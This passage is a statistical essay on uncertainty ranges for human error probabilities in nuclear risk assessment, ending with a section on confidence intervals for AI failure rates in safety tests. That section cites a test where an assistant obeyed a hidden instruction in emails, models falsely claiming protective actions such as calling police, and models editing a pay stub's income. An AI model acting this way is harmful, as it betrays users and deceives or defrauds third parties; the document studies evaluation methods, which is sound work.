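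Response times are more informative, because every run yields a number rather than just a pass or fail. EPRI's operator reliability experiments timed American crews in simulators and fitted lognormal curves to the results. According to the fitted curves for one type of response in pressurised water reactors, one run in ten takes more than twice the median time, one in a hundred more than 3.6 times, and one in a thousand more than 5.5 times. These figures, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency read from published graphs, correspond to a σ of 0.55 and an EF of 2.5. For boiling water reactors, the EF was 3.3. Across three types of response and both types of reactor, the EF ranged from 1.8 to 3.7.

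The agreement among the percentiles is not evidence about the true shape of the distribution, since EPRI had assumed a lognormal. The EFs also do not apply directly to error probabilities, because a time limit turns small differences in speed into large ratios between HEPs. If the time limit is 3.6 times the median response time, the HEP is .01 for a typical crew, .027 for one that takes 25% longer and .003 for one that is faster by the same ratio. These HEPs imply an EF of about 3, which is larger than the Handbook's EF of 2 for variability between people.

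This calculation treats all the spread in times as variation within a single crew, but in the experiments part of it came from differences between crews. A smaller spread within each crew would make the differences in failure probability even larger.

NRC also found that crews at Halden took different paths through the same emergency procedures, whereas most HRA methods assume that written procedures will lead well-trained crews to behave much alike. Teamwork and communication affected whether crews succeeded. In the difficult version of the lost water supply, some crews watched the level readings but were too absorbed in restoring the supply to question them. An analyst who studies one typical crew would miss this variation and would probably give too narrow a range.

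### Experts' own bounds

Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) tested expert estimation for the NRC in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, comparing two techniques on 35 boiling water reactor tasks. In one, experts stated the probabilities directly. In the other, they judged which of two tasks was more likely to go wrong, and the researchers turned many such comparisons into a scale of HEPs. Experts agreed well with one another, and direct estimation was easier and gave better results.

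The researchers also compared the experts' uncertainty bounds with the Handbook's. The comparison can reveal disagreement, but agreement doesn't show that either set is right, because both come from the judgement of people with similar experience. Comer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had the actual error frequencies needed to check the estimates. They argue for using experts on the grounds of consistency, agreement between sources, and cost.

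In other fields, experts' probabilities have sometimes been accurate, but not reliably so. *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982), a review prepared for the same NRC programme, looked at how well calibrated various experts were. People are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

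Weather forecasters did best. In two studies, their stated chances of rain differed from the observed frequencies by only about .03 to .04 on average. They make such forecasts every day, learn the result the next day, and their accuracy counts when they seek promotion. When they forecast quantities for which they don't normally state probabilities, they did no better than other experts. Bankers and stock analysts often did no better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, though share prices may be too close to random for anyone to predict.

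Medical results were mixed but mostly good. In one study, nurses and nursing students estimated how quantities such as birth weight and blood pressure vary in the population. The researchers divided each distribution into ten sections, and the probability the participants assigned to a section was off by .037 on average. Stillwell and colleagues consider this extremely accurate, but an error that size would be substantial at the ends of a 90% range, where each tail should contain a probability of only .05. Doctors tended to overestimate the chance of severe outcomes, perhaps because they especially wanted to avoid missing them.

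HRA analysts are in a worse position than weather forecasters because they estimate rare errors, often for accidents that never happen, and seldom learn the true rate. In the review, knowledge of statistics improved people's probability estimates more than knowledge of the subject did, which suggests that years of control room experience are not enough to produce good ranges.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined experts' forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known. The percentage errors had such fat tails that a few very large errors could dominate the average, and adding more forecasts did not reliably stabilize it. If HEP estimates behave the same way, a lognormal with a modest EF gives too little weight to the worst cases, even if it describes most estimates well.

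### Reading the 5th percentile as the 20th

In the early 1980s, several PRAs corrected for overconfidence by widening the Reactor Safety Study's ranges for component failures. They kept the published bounds but treated them as the 20th and 80th percentiles rather than the 5th and 95th. The bounds then enclose 60% of the probability instead of 90%, which moves the 5th and 95th percentiles further out.

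The 80th percentile of a bell curve is 0.842 standard deviations above the centre, so σ becomes ln(EF) ÷ 0.842 instead of ln(EF) ÷ 1.645. The new EF is the old one raised to the power 1.645 ÷ 0.842, or 1.95. An EF of 3 becomes 8.6, and an EF of 10 becomes 90.

Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, objected that this widening usually went far beyond what the evidence supported. He used an empirical Bayes model, which estimates the width of a distribution from the spread in the data instead of taking it from a rule. The model also allowed for experts' overconfidence in their own estimates. In one case, the widened curve was more than 100 times broader than the one his model gave. In another, the most he could justify was treating the stated bounds as the 12th and 88th percentiles. The table compares that reading with the other two.

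| Stated EF | EF if the bounds are the 12th and 88th percentiles | EF if they are the 20th and 80th | Mean ÷ median as stated | Mean ÷ median at the 12th and 88th | Mean ÷ median at the 20th and 80th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 23 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 90 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 42 |

Martz's cases were equipment failure rates, for which analysts had records from several sources. An HEP usually has less evidence behind it, so his 12% is not necessarily the right limit for human error. The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis* the following year. In *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis*, Apostolakis (1985) considered how good the experts are, and Martz replied in the same issue.

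Some independent evidence supports a large correction. EPRI's correction to the Reactor Safety Study's overall bounds would raise an EF of 3.2 to 11.4, and reading the same bounds as the 20th and 80th percentiles raises it to 9.5. The spread between teams for the tube rupture at Halden has an EF of about 25, close to what Martz's reading gives for a stated EF of 10. Both comparisons are rough, since EPRI's correction concerns a whole study's estimate of risk and the Halden spread includes the effect of the choice of method.

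Swain and Guttmann had already widened the Handbook's ranges by judgement, so correcting them for overconfidence under either reading may count the same doubt twice. A single rule would also widen the well-supported range for the petty officers' meter readings by the same power as the range around the .10 for an inattentive checker, which is a guess and deserves more suspicion.

Widening also raises the mean, which is a serious problem for an HEP because it can't exceed one. With a median of .01 and an EF of 10, the 20th-percentile reading gives a mean of .42 and a 95th percentile of .9. About 85% of that mean comes from the part of the lognormal curve above one. If the analyst counts those values as one, the mean falls to .11, which is still four times the mean before widening. An analyst who believes the median is right will therefore expect many more errors than before.

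The rule also doesn't account for whether an estimate is too high or too low. In the examinations, ASEP's highest estimates were on average eight times too high, and widening the upper side of those ranges makes them worse. The estimates for the hardest events at Halden most needed a higher upper bound. The ASEP team's estimate for the event at which every crew failed was .025. With an EF of 10, the rule gives a range from .0003 to more than 1, which includes the true value but is wide enough to include almost any other.

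## How the ranges change an estimate of system risk

Correcting a range for overconfidence is worthwhile only if the wider range changes a PRA's estimate of how often accidents happen. *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bohn, Wheeler and Parry, 1988), a review for the NRC, divides the analysis of uncertainty in that estimate into three parts: describing the uncertainty in the inputs, carrying it through the model, and finding which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in the result.

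### Products and sums

If several independent errors must all happen before an accident follows, and each HEP is lognormal, an analyst can work out the range for the whole sequence by hand, by multiplying the medians and adding the squares of σ. Since σ is proportional to ln(EF), the error factors (EFs) combine directly:

EF of the product = exp(√[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + …])

Multiplying two HEPs that each have an EF of 10 gives a product with an EF of 26, not 100. Multiplying by a third HEP with an EF of 10 raises the EF to 54. If one HEP has an EF of 10 and the other an EF of 3, the product has an EF of 12.8, so the less certain input largely determines the width of the product's range.

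Braband and Schäbe suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the first addition or multiplication increases the standard deviation by about 50%, and each further operation adds about 30%. An analyst who needs a result accurate to a band spanning a factor of 10 should therefore put the inputs in narrower bands, such as half a power of ten. By the formula above, two inputs whose 90% ranges each span a factor of 10 give a product whose range spans a factor of 26. If each input spans half a power of ten, the product spans a factor of 5.

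Sums behave differently, because an error factor measures width relative to the median. If 20 independent accident sequences contribute equally to the risk, and each has an EF of 10, the total has an EF of a little over 2, since high and low values partly cancel. If all 20 frequencies depend on the same unknown number, they don't cancel, and the total also has an EF of 10. The mean of the total is the same in both cases.

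### Monte Carlo sampling

Calculating risk from a fault tree involves both adding and multiplying probabilities, so there is usually no simple formula for the distribution of the result. Analysts use Monte Carlo sampling instead. A computer picks a possible value for each uncertain input, calculates the risk from those values, and repeats this thousands of times.

In the earlier example of the plant with one cooling line, the median frequency of a pipe break is .0001 a year, and the valve may be jammed (.001), closed for a test (.001) or left closed by a forgetful operator (.003). We assume that the pipe break and the jammed valve have an EF of 10, the forgotten step has an EF of 3, and plant records show exactly how long the tests take.

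For each uncertain input, the computer draws a random number z from a standard bell curve and sets the input to its median × exp(σz). In one trial, z might be 1.2 for the pipe break, −0.5 for the jam and 0.8 for the forgotten step. The pipe then breaks .00054 times a year, the valve jams with a probability of .0005, and the operator forgets with a probability of .0051. The probabilities of the three reasons for a shut valve add up to .0066. Multiplying that sum by the frequency of the break gives 3.5 losses of cooling in a million years. The computer stores this result and repeats the process with new draws.

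When the trials are sorted from lowest to highest, the middle one is the median, and the 90% range is what remains after removing the lowest and highest 5%. The median is about 0.6 losses per million years, and the range runs from roughly 0.05 to 7. The mean is 2 per million years, four times the figure from combining the individual medians. Most of the range's width comes from the pipe. Raising the EF for the forgotten step from 3 to 10 would raise the mean to 3.1 per million years.

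We can check the mean without sampling, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The three reasons have means of .0027, .001 and .00375, which add up to .0074. Multiplying by the pipe's mean of .00027 gives 2 in a million again. We still need sampling for the percentiles, and for cases where the inputs are not independent.

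Wide distributions need many trials, because a few very high results determine much of the mean. In this example, 1,000 trials would still leave a standard error of about 11% in the mean. Latin hypercube sampling uses trials more efficiently. It divides each input's distribution into as many equally probable slices as there are trials and draws one value from each slice, so the sample always includes some values from the tails. It then pairs the values for different inputs at random. Bohn and colleagues recommended this method for a PRA of the LaSalle plant in Illinois. They wanted to sample alternative modelling assumptions along with the failure probabilities, which would include some of the model uncertainty that an HEP's own range leaves out.

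### One unknown value used twice

Suppose an accident requires errors by two operators at separate panels, and the analyst gives each error an HEP with a median of .01 and an EF of 10. The product of the medians is .0001. To get the mean of the product, the analyst has to decide whether the two unknown HEPs are separate quantities or the same one.

If the two operators' HEPs are separate estimates, the computer draws a value for each in every trial. Each HEP has a mean of .027, and their product has a mean of .0007. But both HEPs may come from the same table entry, and an entry that is ten times too low makes both ten times too low. In that case the computer should draw one value per trial and square it, which gives a mean of .005.

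For HEPs with a median of m, the calculation is:

separate values: mean = [m × exp(σ²/2)]² = m² × exp(σ²)

one shared value: mean = m² × exp[(2σ)²/2] = m² × exp(2σ²)

The second line follows because squaring a lognormal squares its median and doubles its σ. Dividing the second mean by the first gives exp(σ²), which is 7.1 for an EF of 10. For three errors, the same steps give a ratio of exp(3σ²).

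| EF | σ² | Shared ÷ separate, two errors | Shared ÷ separate, three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 7.1 | 360 |

Analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. It occurs with any distribution, not only the lognormal, because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For two errors, the ratio of the mean of the square to the square of the mean is therefore 1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)². Copies of one AI model have the same effect on an estimate because they share an unknown failure rate.

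The state-of-knowledge correlation is different from dependence between errors, such as that between the lapses of one operator who has to reopen two valves. In the example above, only the analyst's doubts about the two operators are connected. The operators may never have met, and one's error has no influence on the other's. An analyst may need to allow for both effects. Under the Handbook's high dependence, the mean joint probability would be .016, three times higher again.

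Only the part of the range that the errors have in common should count toward the ratio. In the meter-reading example, the analyst's ignorance had an EF of 3 and differences between crews had an EF of 2. If two different crews each have to make an error, the errors share only the analyst's ignorance, and the ratio is 1.6. If one crew makes both errors, they also share that crew's skill, and the ratio is 1.9. An analyst who is given a single EF for everything can't tell which calculation to do.

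### Why the total often hardly moves

Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, discusses this correlation for the Korean nuclear regulator's technical institute. (PSA is another name for PRA.) Ignoring the correlation makes both the mean and the uncertainty too low. But in several PRAs that included it, the mean from sampling differed very little from the point estimate, which is calculated by putting each input's mean into the model.

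Choi gives two reasons. First, many different failures contribute to the frequency of core damage, and only some of them combine events with a shared unknown. Second, plants collect their own data, which replace some of the shared figures. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If 2% of the frequency comes from pairs of errors that share a value with an EF of 10, including the correlation raises the total by about 12%. With an EF of 3, it raises the total by about 1%.

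This is reassuring about the total but not about any particular sequence, which may be several times more frequent than estimated. Worse, the analyst may never see the sequence, because PRA software discards combinations of failures below a chosen frequency to keep the calculation manageable. Choi warns that ignoring the correlation can make the software discard the wrong ones. In the example of the two operators, a cutoff of .001 would remove the pair if the analyst used .0007, although the correct figure is several times above the cutoff.

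The American standard for PRAs therefore has rules about the correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the NRC's approach. According to Choi's summary of the NRC's position, even the simplest analysis must establish whether the correlation is important in the significant sequences. These are the sequences that together make up 95% of the core damage frequency, or that individually contribute more than 1%. If it is, the analyst has to sample. EPRI's companion guidance, which Choi quotes, allows a point estimate if none of the combinations that dominate the result contain two events with a shared unknown. Otherwise it requires enough samples to show that the mean has settled. For the two operators, simple sampling would need about 250,000 trials to get the mean of the squared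 lognormal to within a standard error of 10%.

### How much the shape matters

Swain and Guttmann argue in the Handbook that the choice of assumed distribution is relatively unimportant. They draw on evidence including sensitivity runs that William Vesely made for the Reactor Safety Study and the work of Mills and Hatfield, whose task times fitted Weibull curves best.

If the errors are independent, the mean of their product depends only on their separate means, so a lognormal and a gamma distribution with the same mean give the same mean risk. However, analysts often start from the bounds of a range, and distributions with the same bounds can have different means. If .0001 and .01 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is .0027 for a lognormal, about .0031 for a gamma distribution, and .0025 for a distribution that is uniform on a log scale. These differences are small for a PRA, but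 a normal distribution with the same bounds has a mean of .005, nearly twice the lognormal's.

The shape is therefore unimportant if the candidate distributions all have a peak at the low end and a tail towards high probabilities, and if the analyst fits them to the same range. The width still matters. Suppose that an accident requires three independent errors, each with a median HEP of .01. The mean probability of all three is 2 in a million if each EF is 3 and 19 in a million if each EF is 10. Switching between plausible curves at an EF of 3 would not change the mean nearly as much.

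The shape of the distribution also matters more when events share the same unknown HEP, because the mean system risk then depends on the average of the squared HEP, or of a higher power. Squaring gives extra weight to the far end of the upper tail, where distributions with the same 5th and 95th percentiles can still differ greatly.

### Probabilities above one

A lognormal's upper tail can also extend past 1, which is impossible for an HEP. With a median of .1 and an EF of 10, the 95th percentile is 1, so 5% of the distribution lies above 1. Those values contribute 40% of the mean, which is .27.

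The problem appears at lower medians when errors share a value. For the two operators, with a median of .01, only about one draw in 2,000 is above 1, but after squaring, those draws contribute 31% of the mean of .005. Counting them as 1 lowers the mean to .004, which is still nearly six times the figure for separate values. With three operators, the uncorrected lognormal gives a mean of .0068 for all three errors, which is impossible because it exceeds the .005 for two of them.

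Analysts can keep sampled probabilities from exceeding 1 by truncating the distribution in one of two ways. If the computer rejects any draw above 1 and tries again, a lognormal with a median of .1 and an EF of 10 becomes a distribution with a mean of .17 and a median of .09. If the computer changes each such draw to 1, the median stays at .1 and the mean is .21. The second method treats 5% of draws as certain failure, which the analyst may not have intended. A PRA should specify which method it uses, because the second gives a mean about a quarter higher.

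Another repair is to use smaller factors for large HEPs, as the Handbook does. The 95th percentile stays at or below 1 only if the EF is no larger than 1 divided by the median, so the limit is 10 for a median of .1 and 2 for a median of .5. Even within this limit, some of the distribution can lie above 1. With a median of .1 and an EF of 5, the upper bound is .5, but about 1% of the distribution is still above 1. The smaller factor also narrows the range for arithmetical reasons, even if the analyst knows no more. At Halden, estimates were furthest off for the hardest events, where the analysts' uncertainty should have been large.

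### SPAR-H and the beta distribution

The third repair is to replace the lognormal with the beta distribution, which can't go above 1. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) does this. NRC analysts use SPAR-H for tasks such as judging how much risk an inspection finding represents.

The nominal HEP is .01 for diagnosis and .001 for action. Eight performance shaping factors, including available time, stress, complexity and the quality of procedures, each have a multiplier. Suppose that a diagnosis takes place under extreme stress (× 5), is highly complex (× 5) and relies on poorly designed displays (× 10). The multipliers come to 250, and .01 × 250 is 2.5, which is not a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula:

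HEP = (nominal HEP × multipliers) ÷ [nominal HEP × (multipliers − 1) + 1]

This gives 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or .72. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the HEP stays below 1 however large the multipliers are. Here the nominal odds are 1 to 99 and the adjusted odds are 250 to 99.

SPAR-H treats the final HEP as the mean of a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α ÷ (α + β). The mean fixes only the ratio of the parameters, so SPAR-H also needs a rule to set the distribution's width. It uses the constrained noninformative prior, which Atwood (1994) developed in *Constrained Noninformative Priors* for risk assessments where analysts know little beyond a rough average.

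People who claim to know nothing about a failure probability usually start from the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½ and therefore a mean of ½. Atwood thought it ridiculous to start by assuming that a safety system is out of service half the time. With few observations, that assumption strongly affects the estimate. His example is an emergency water injection system in boiling water reactors, which was out of service for testing or maintenance on 1 of 63 demands over seven years. In 1993 there were only two demands, and the system was in service for both. The Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of .5 ÷ 3, or .17, for that year, about ten times the seven-year rate.

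Atwood kept the idea of ignorance but fixed the mean. He converted the failure probability to the arcsine of its square root, a scale on which the same amount of data is about equally informative everywhere and a flat curve is the Jeffreys prior. He then looked for the flattest curve on that scale that gives the failure probability the mean the analyst specified. The flattest curve is the one with maximum entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Because this curve is hard to calculate with, he replaced it with a beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. For a mean of .01, α is .4848 and β is 48.00. The approximation is good at the upper end, since at that mean the exact curve has 95.1% of its weight below the beta's 95th percentile.

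The table compares these beta distributions with lognormals that have the same means.

| Mean HEP | Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | SPAR-H's beta | .000034 | .0045 | .039 |
| .01 | Lognormal, EF 10 | .00038 | .0038 | .038 |
| .01 | Lognormal, EF 3 | .0027 | .0080 | .024 |
| .1 | SPAR-H's beta | .00004 | .036 | .42 |
| .1 | Lognormal, EF 10 | .0038 | .038 | .38 |

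At the upper end, SPAR-H's beta distribution is almost the same as a lognormal with an EF of 10, the largest factor in the Handbook's general guidelines, but it extends much lower at the other end. For a mean of .01, its 5th percentile is a tenth of the lognormal's and below .00005, the smallest lower bound the Handbook allows for any error. That percentile hardly changes when the mean rises to .1. The lower bound follows from the decision to assume as little as possible beyond the mean, so it is not an estimate of how well the best crews perform. Such a low bound does little harm in a PRA, because low values contribute almost nothing to the mean risk.

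The difference in the upper tail, beyond the 95th percentile, has more effect. If two errors share one unknown HEP with a mean of .01, the mean probability that both occur is .0003 with SPAR-H's beta and .0007 with the lognormal that has an EF of 10. The second result is more than twice the first, although the two distributions have the same mean and nearly the same upper bound.

A practical advantage of the beta is that analysts can update it with new data by adding the observed errors to α and the observed successes to β. If crews succeed on 20 out of 20 attempts, a mean of .01 becomes .4848 ÷ 68.48, or .0071. But the method gives the same range to every HEP with the same mean, whether the HEP is based on thousands of counted errors or on a guess. The distribution also has an odd shape for large HEPs. At a mean of .5 it is the Jeffreys prior, which peaks at 0 and 1 and puts 41% of its weight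 below .1 or above .9. An analyst who writes .5 to mean that about half of all crews would fail may not agree that any given crew's chance of failure is so likely to be near 0 or 1.

### What a wide range costs an applicant

A wide range can make a plant fail a regulator's limit if the limit applies to the mean, but not if it applies to the median. Suppose an accident sequence has a median frequency of 1 in 100,000 years and the limit is 5 in 100,000. If the limit applies to the median, the plant passes at any EF, and the owner gains nothing by studying the sequence further. If it applies to the mean, the plant passes at an EF of 3 (a mean of 1.25 in 100,000) and at an EF of 10 (2.7), but fails at an EF of 30 (8.5).

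American practice is based on means. Choi quotes the PRA standard, whose two more demanding categories call for a mean core damage frequency that takes the state-of-knowledge correlation into account. For a given median, greater uncertainty raises the mean, so the owner in the example can bring the mean below the limit without changing anything at the plant, either by collecting enough data to reduce the EF from 30 to 10 or by arguing that the EF was 10 all along. Reviewers therefore have reason to examine the widths as closely as the central values, especially since many of the widths are judgements.

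How much a wider range raises the risk estimate also depends on whether the inputs are medians or means. If the analyst takes a Handbook value as a median, a wider range raises the mean HEP. A SPAR-H value is already a mean, so the range doesn't change the mean risk from independent errors. It raises the estimate only when errors share an unknown HEP. For two such errors with a mean of .01, it triples the estimated probability that both occur.

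The worst combination is to set the risk limit on the median and state the inputs as means, because widening a range around a fixed mean lowers the median. An owner who raised the EF from 3 to 10 would then report a lower risk, by a factor of about two for one error probability and more than four for the product of two.

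## What makes an AI failure rate uncertain

Unlike most HEPs, an AI failure rate is estimated from counted trials, so testers can calculate a sampling interval for it. That interval covers only the uncertainty from running a limited number of trials. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice and wording of prompts, the grader, the software around the model, and differences between the test and real use. In several recent studies, changing only the wording moved the rate far outside the sampling interval.

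### The number of trials

In the email test, the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction in 12 of 500 runs, a rate of .024. If the runs are independent, two standard methods give an interval for the true rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|x − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

where x is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. These are the rates that put the observed result within 1.96 standard deviations of what the tester should expect. For 12 failures in 500, they run from .014 to .041. The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper end is the rate at which 12 or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which 12 or more would. This gives .012 to .042. AI testers usually report 95% intervals, while an EF describes a 90% range. On the same basis, the Clopper-Pearson interval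 has an EF of about 1.7.

If instead none of the 500 runs had failed, the simplest textbook interval, x ± 1.96 × √[x × (1 − x) ÷ n], would be 0 ± 0, wrongly implying that the failure rate is known exactly. The ordinary bootstrap has the same defect. It draws 500 results at random from the 500 observed, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. With no failures among the observed results, no resample can contain one, so this interval also has zero width.

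To get a valid upper bound, the tester finds the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = .05, so p = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an AI system has no failures in n runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of .05, which is −3.0. For 500 clean runs, the bound is .6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule, which dates from 1983, to published safety tests. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of .57%, and a clean result on 2,100 prompts gives .14%. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7 ÷ n by Clopper-Pearson and 3.8 ÷ n by Wilson.

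The next table, from Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes a test without failure.

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| .001 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| .0001 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| .00001 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A clean test is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be .01 or .005. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidates are .001 and .0005, it falls only to 44%. With this second pair, a failure on a single prompt would change the probability more than the 520 clean prompts do.

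### Repeats of the same prompt

The 500 runs in the email test are not independent, because the testers ran each of 100 messages five times. Some messages are more persuasive than others, and a message that fools the assistant once will probably fool it again. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With m repeats of each prompt, the variance of the measured rate rises by a factor called the design effect:

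design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ design effect

Take 100 prompts with 50 repeats each and a ρ of .2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × .2, or 10.8, so the 5,000 trials are worth about 460 independent ones. More repeats hardly help. With 1,000 repeats of each prompt, the 100,000 trials are worth 498, and no number of repeats can take the total above 100 ÷ .2, or 500. The reason is visible when the variance is split in two, with k for the number of prompts:

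variance of the rate = p × (1 − p) × [ρ ÷ k + (1 − ρ) ÷ (k × m)]

Repeats shrink only the second term. To shrink the first, testers have to write new prompts.

The total number of failures does not determine ρ. The 12 failures in the email test could come from 12 different messages that each caused one failure, or from three messages that each caused a failure four times in five, which makes ρ about .8. In the second case, the uncertainty is mainly about how common such messages are. Three in 100 has a Clopper-Pearson interval of .006 to .085. If each such message causes a failure four times in five, the failure rate could be from about .005 to .068, compared with .012 to .042 when the repeats are ignored.

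Kaur warns against putting the effective number of trials into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials. A better approach is a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. If all 5,000 trials in the example had been clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of .06% if the trials were independent and .65% using the effective number of trials, 460. The beta-binomial with a ρ of .2 gives about .28%. But the tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, and has to take it from other tests. In the worst case, with a ρ of 1, the 50 repeats add no information and the bound is 3%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes other uses of such models for a single AI system tested repeatedly, including analysis of how sensitive it is to changes.

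Testers also have to decide what counts as one cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents act illegally under EU law, has 600 requests made by varying 60 originals. It runs each request ten times and widens the standard error to account for the shared originals. The formula adds a term for every pair of requests from the same original, and the term is positive when both scored above average or both below it.

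When a human tester attacks a model interactively, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 messages, because the tester chooses each message based on the last answer. An independent repeat would need a different person or a fresh start.

One of Kaur's examples shows how published figures can hide the problem. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response from its Claude 2 model, which gives a 95% interval of .33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic published only the count of prompts. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of .24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses.

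A bootstrap can allow for clusters if it resamples prompts instead of runs. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of AI brand recommendations, used 50 prompts and 750 runs for each condition in one set of tests. It resampled the 50 prompts 1,000 times and got appreciably wider intervals than Wilson's. Even with this method, the interval has zero width if no prompt ever fails.

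The prompts count as a sample only if the question is also about other prompts like them. *New Report*, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology's February 2026 announcement of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a fixed set, only the second term of the variance formula matters. With 100 prompts, 50 repeats, a ρ of .2 and a failure rate of .024, the 95% margin is about ±.004 for those 100 prompts and ±.014 for prompts like them. The larger margin applies to estimates of how often the email assistant will fail on next month's messages.

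NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system. In its tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, these gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they require more assumptions. HiBayES, a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach using Bayesian multilevel models and is meant to work with fewer than 20 data points. With so few, the result will depend heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand, as it does for an HEP.

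### Official guidance

Most official advice concerns these two sources of uncertainty. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalize results beyond a test's intended scope, according to ExecutiveGov.

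NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government bodies that test AI, with ten members including the United States, Britain and the European Union, recommends running several trials of each item, choosing the number of items by a power analysis and reporting uncertainty with every result. It is mainly about capability tests and excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. A failure rate like the one in the email test is therefore largely outside its scope.

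Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly repeated trials were correlated.

### Wording and setting

A model's failure rate on one kind of task can change greatly with the form of the request. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, tested whether eight models would claim to have taken protective actions they had no means of taking, such as calling the police. Each model played the assistant at a place such as a water park, a bar or a library. In one version of each scene, a single person described an incident and asked for help. In the other, the people involved argued with each other in front of the assistant. Claude Sonnet 5 made such claims in 10% of sessions with one speaker and 97% with several, averaged over six scenes with 100 sessions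 each. All eight models made them more often with several speakers, though GPT-5.6's rate rose only from 16% to 44%.

The 10% is an average of very different rates. With one speaker, Claude's rate was 57% for a dispute over a poolside spot and between 0% and 2% for the other five scenes. By the design effect, the 600 sessions therefore give roughly as much information as a dozen independent ones. When the subject was violence between partners, Claude's rate was at most 10% in either format, although the injuries were more serious. Lee suggests that safety training gives models a set response for that subject, but did not test this directly. Each condition also had only one wording, so the effect of the format could partly come from those particular sentences.

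In *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to raise the income on a pay stub from $3,250 to $5,850, using three wordings and ten trials of each. The models tried to make the edit in 14.1% of trials when the user mentioned a loan application, 33.1% when the user gave no reason, and 66.2% when the user said the file had been misprinted. GPT-6 Astra refused all ten requests that mentioned a loan and made the edit in all ten that gave no reason.

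If we treat the three wordings as a sample of possible wordings, the logarithms of their pooled rates have a standard deviation of 0.78, which corresponds to an EF of about 3.6. The sampling interval for the 14.1% rate has an EF of only 1.4. Three wordings chosen by researchers are a poor sample, but the comparison gives an idea of how much uncertainty an interval based on one wording can leave out. Ren and colleagues say that their Wilson intervals don't account for the variety of possible scenarios, changes in how requests are routed to the models, or dependence between results from one provider.

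The rule for marking an edit as a failure is also uncertain, because the file was labelled as a placeholder test document and a correction to a real pay stub can be legitimate. Claude Sonnet gave the label as its reason for one edit. Ren and colleagues therefore avoid calling the changes between wordings a bypass of the models' safeguards.

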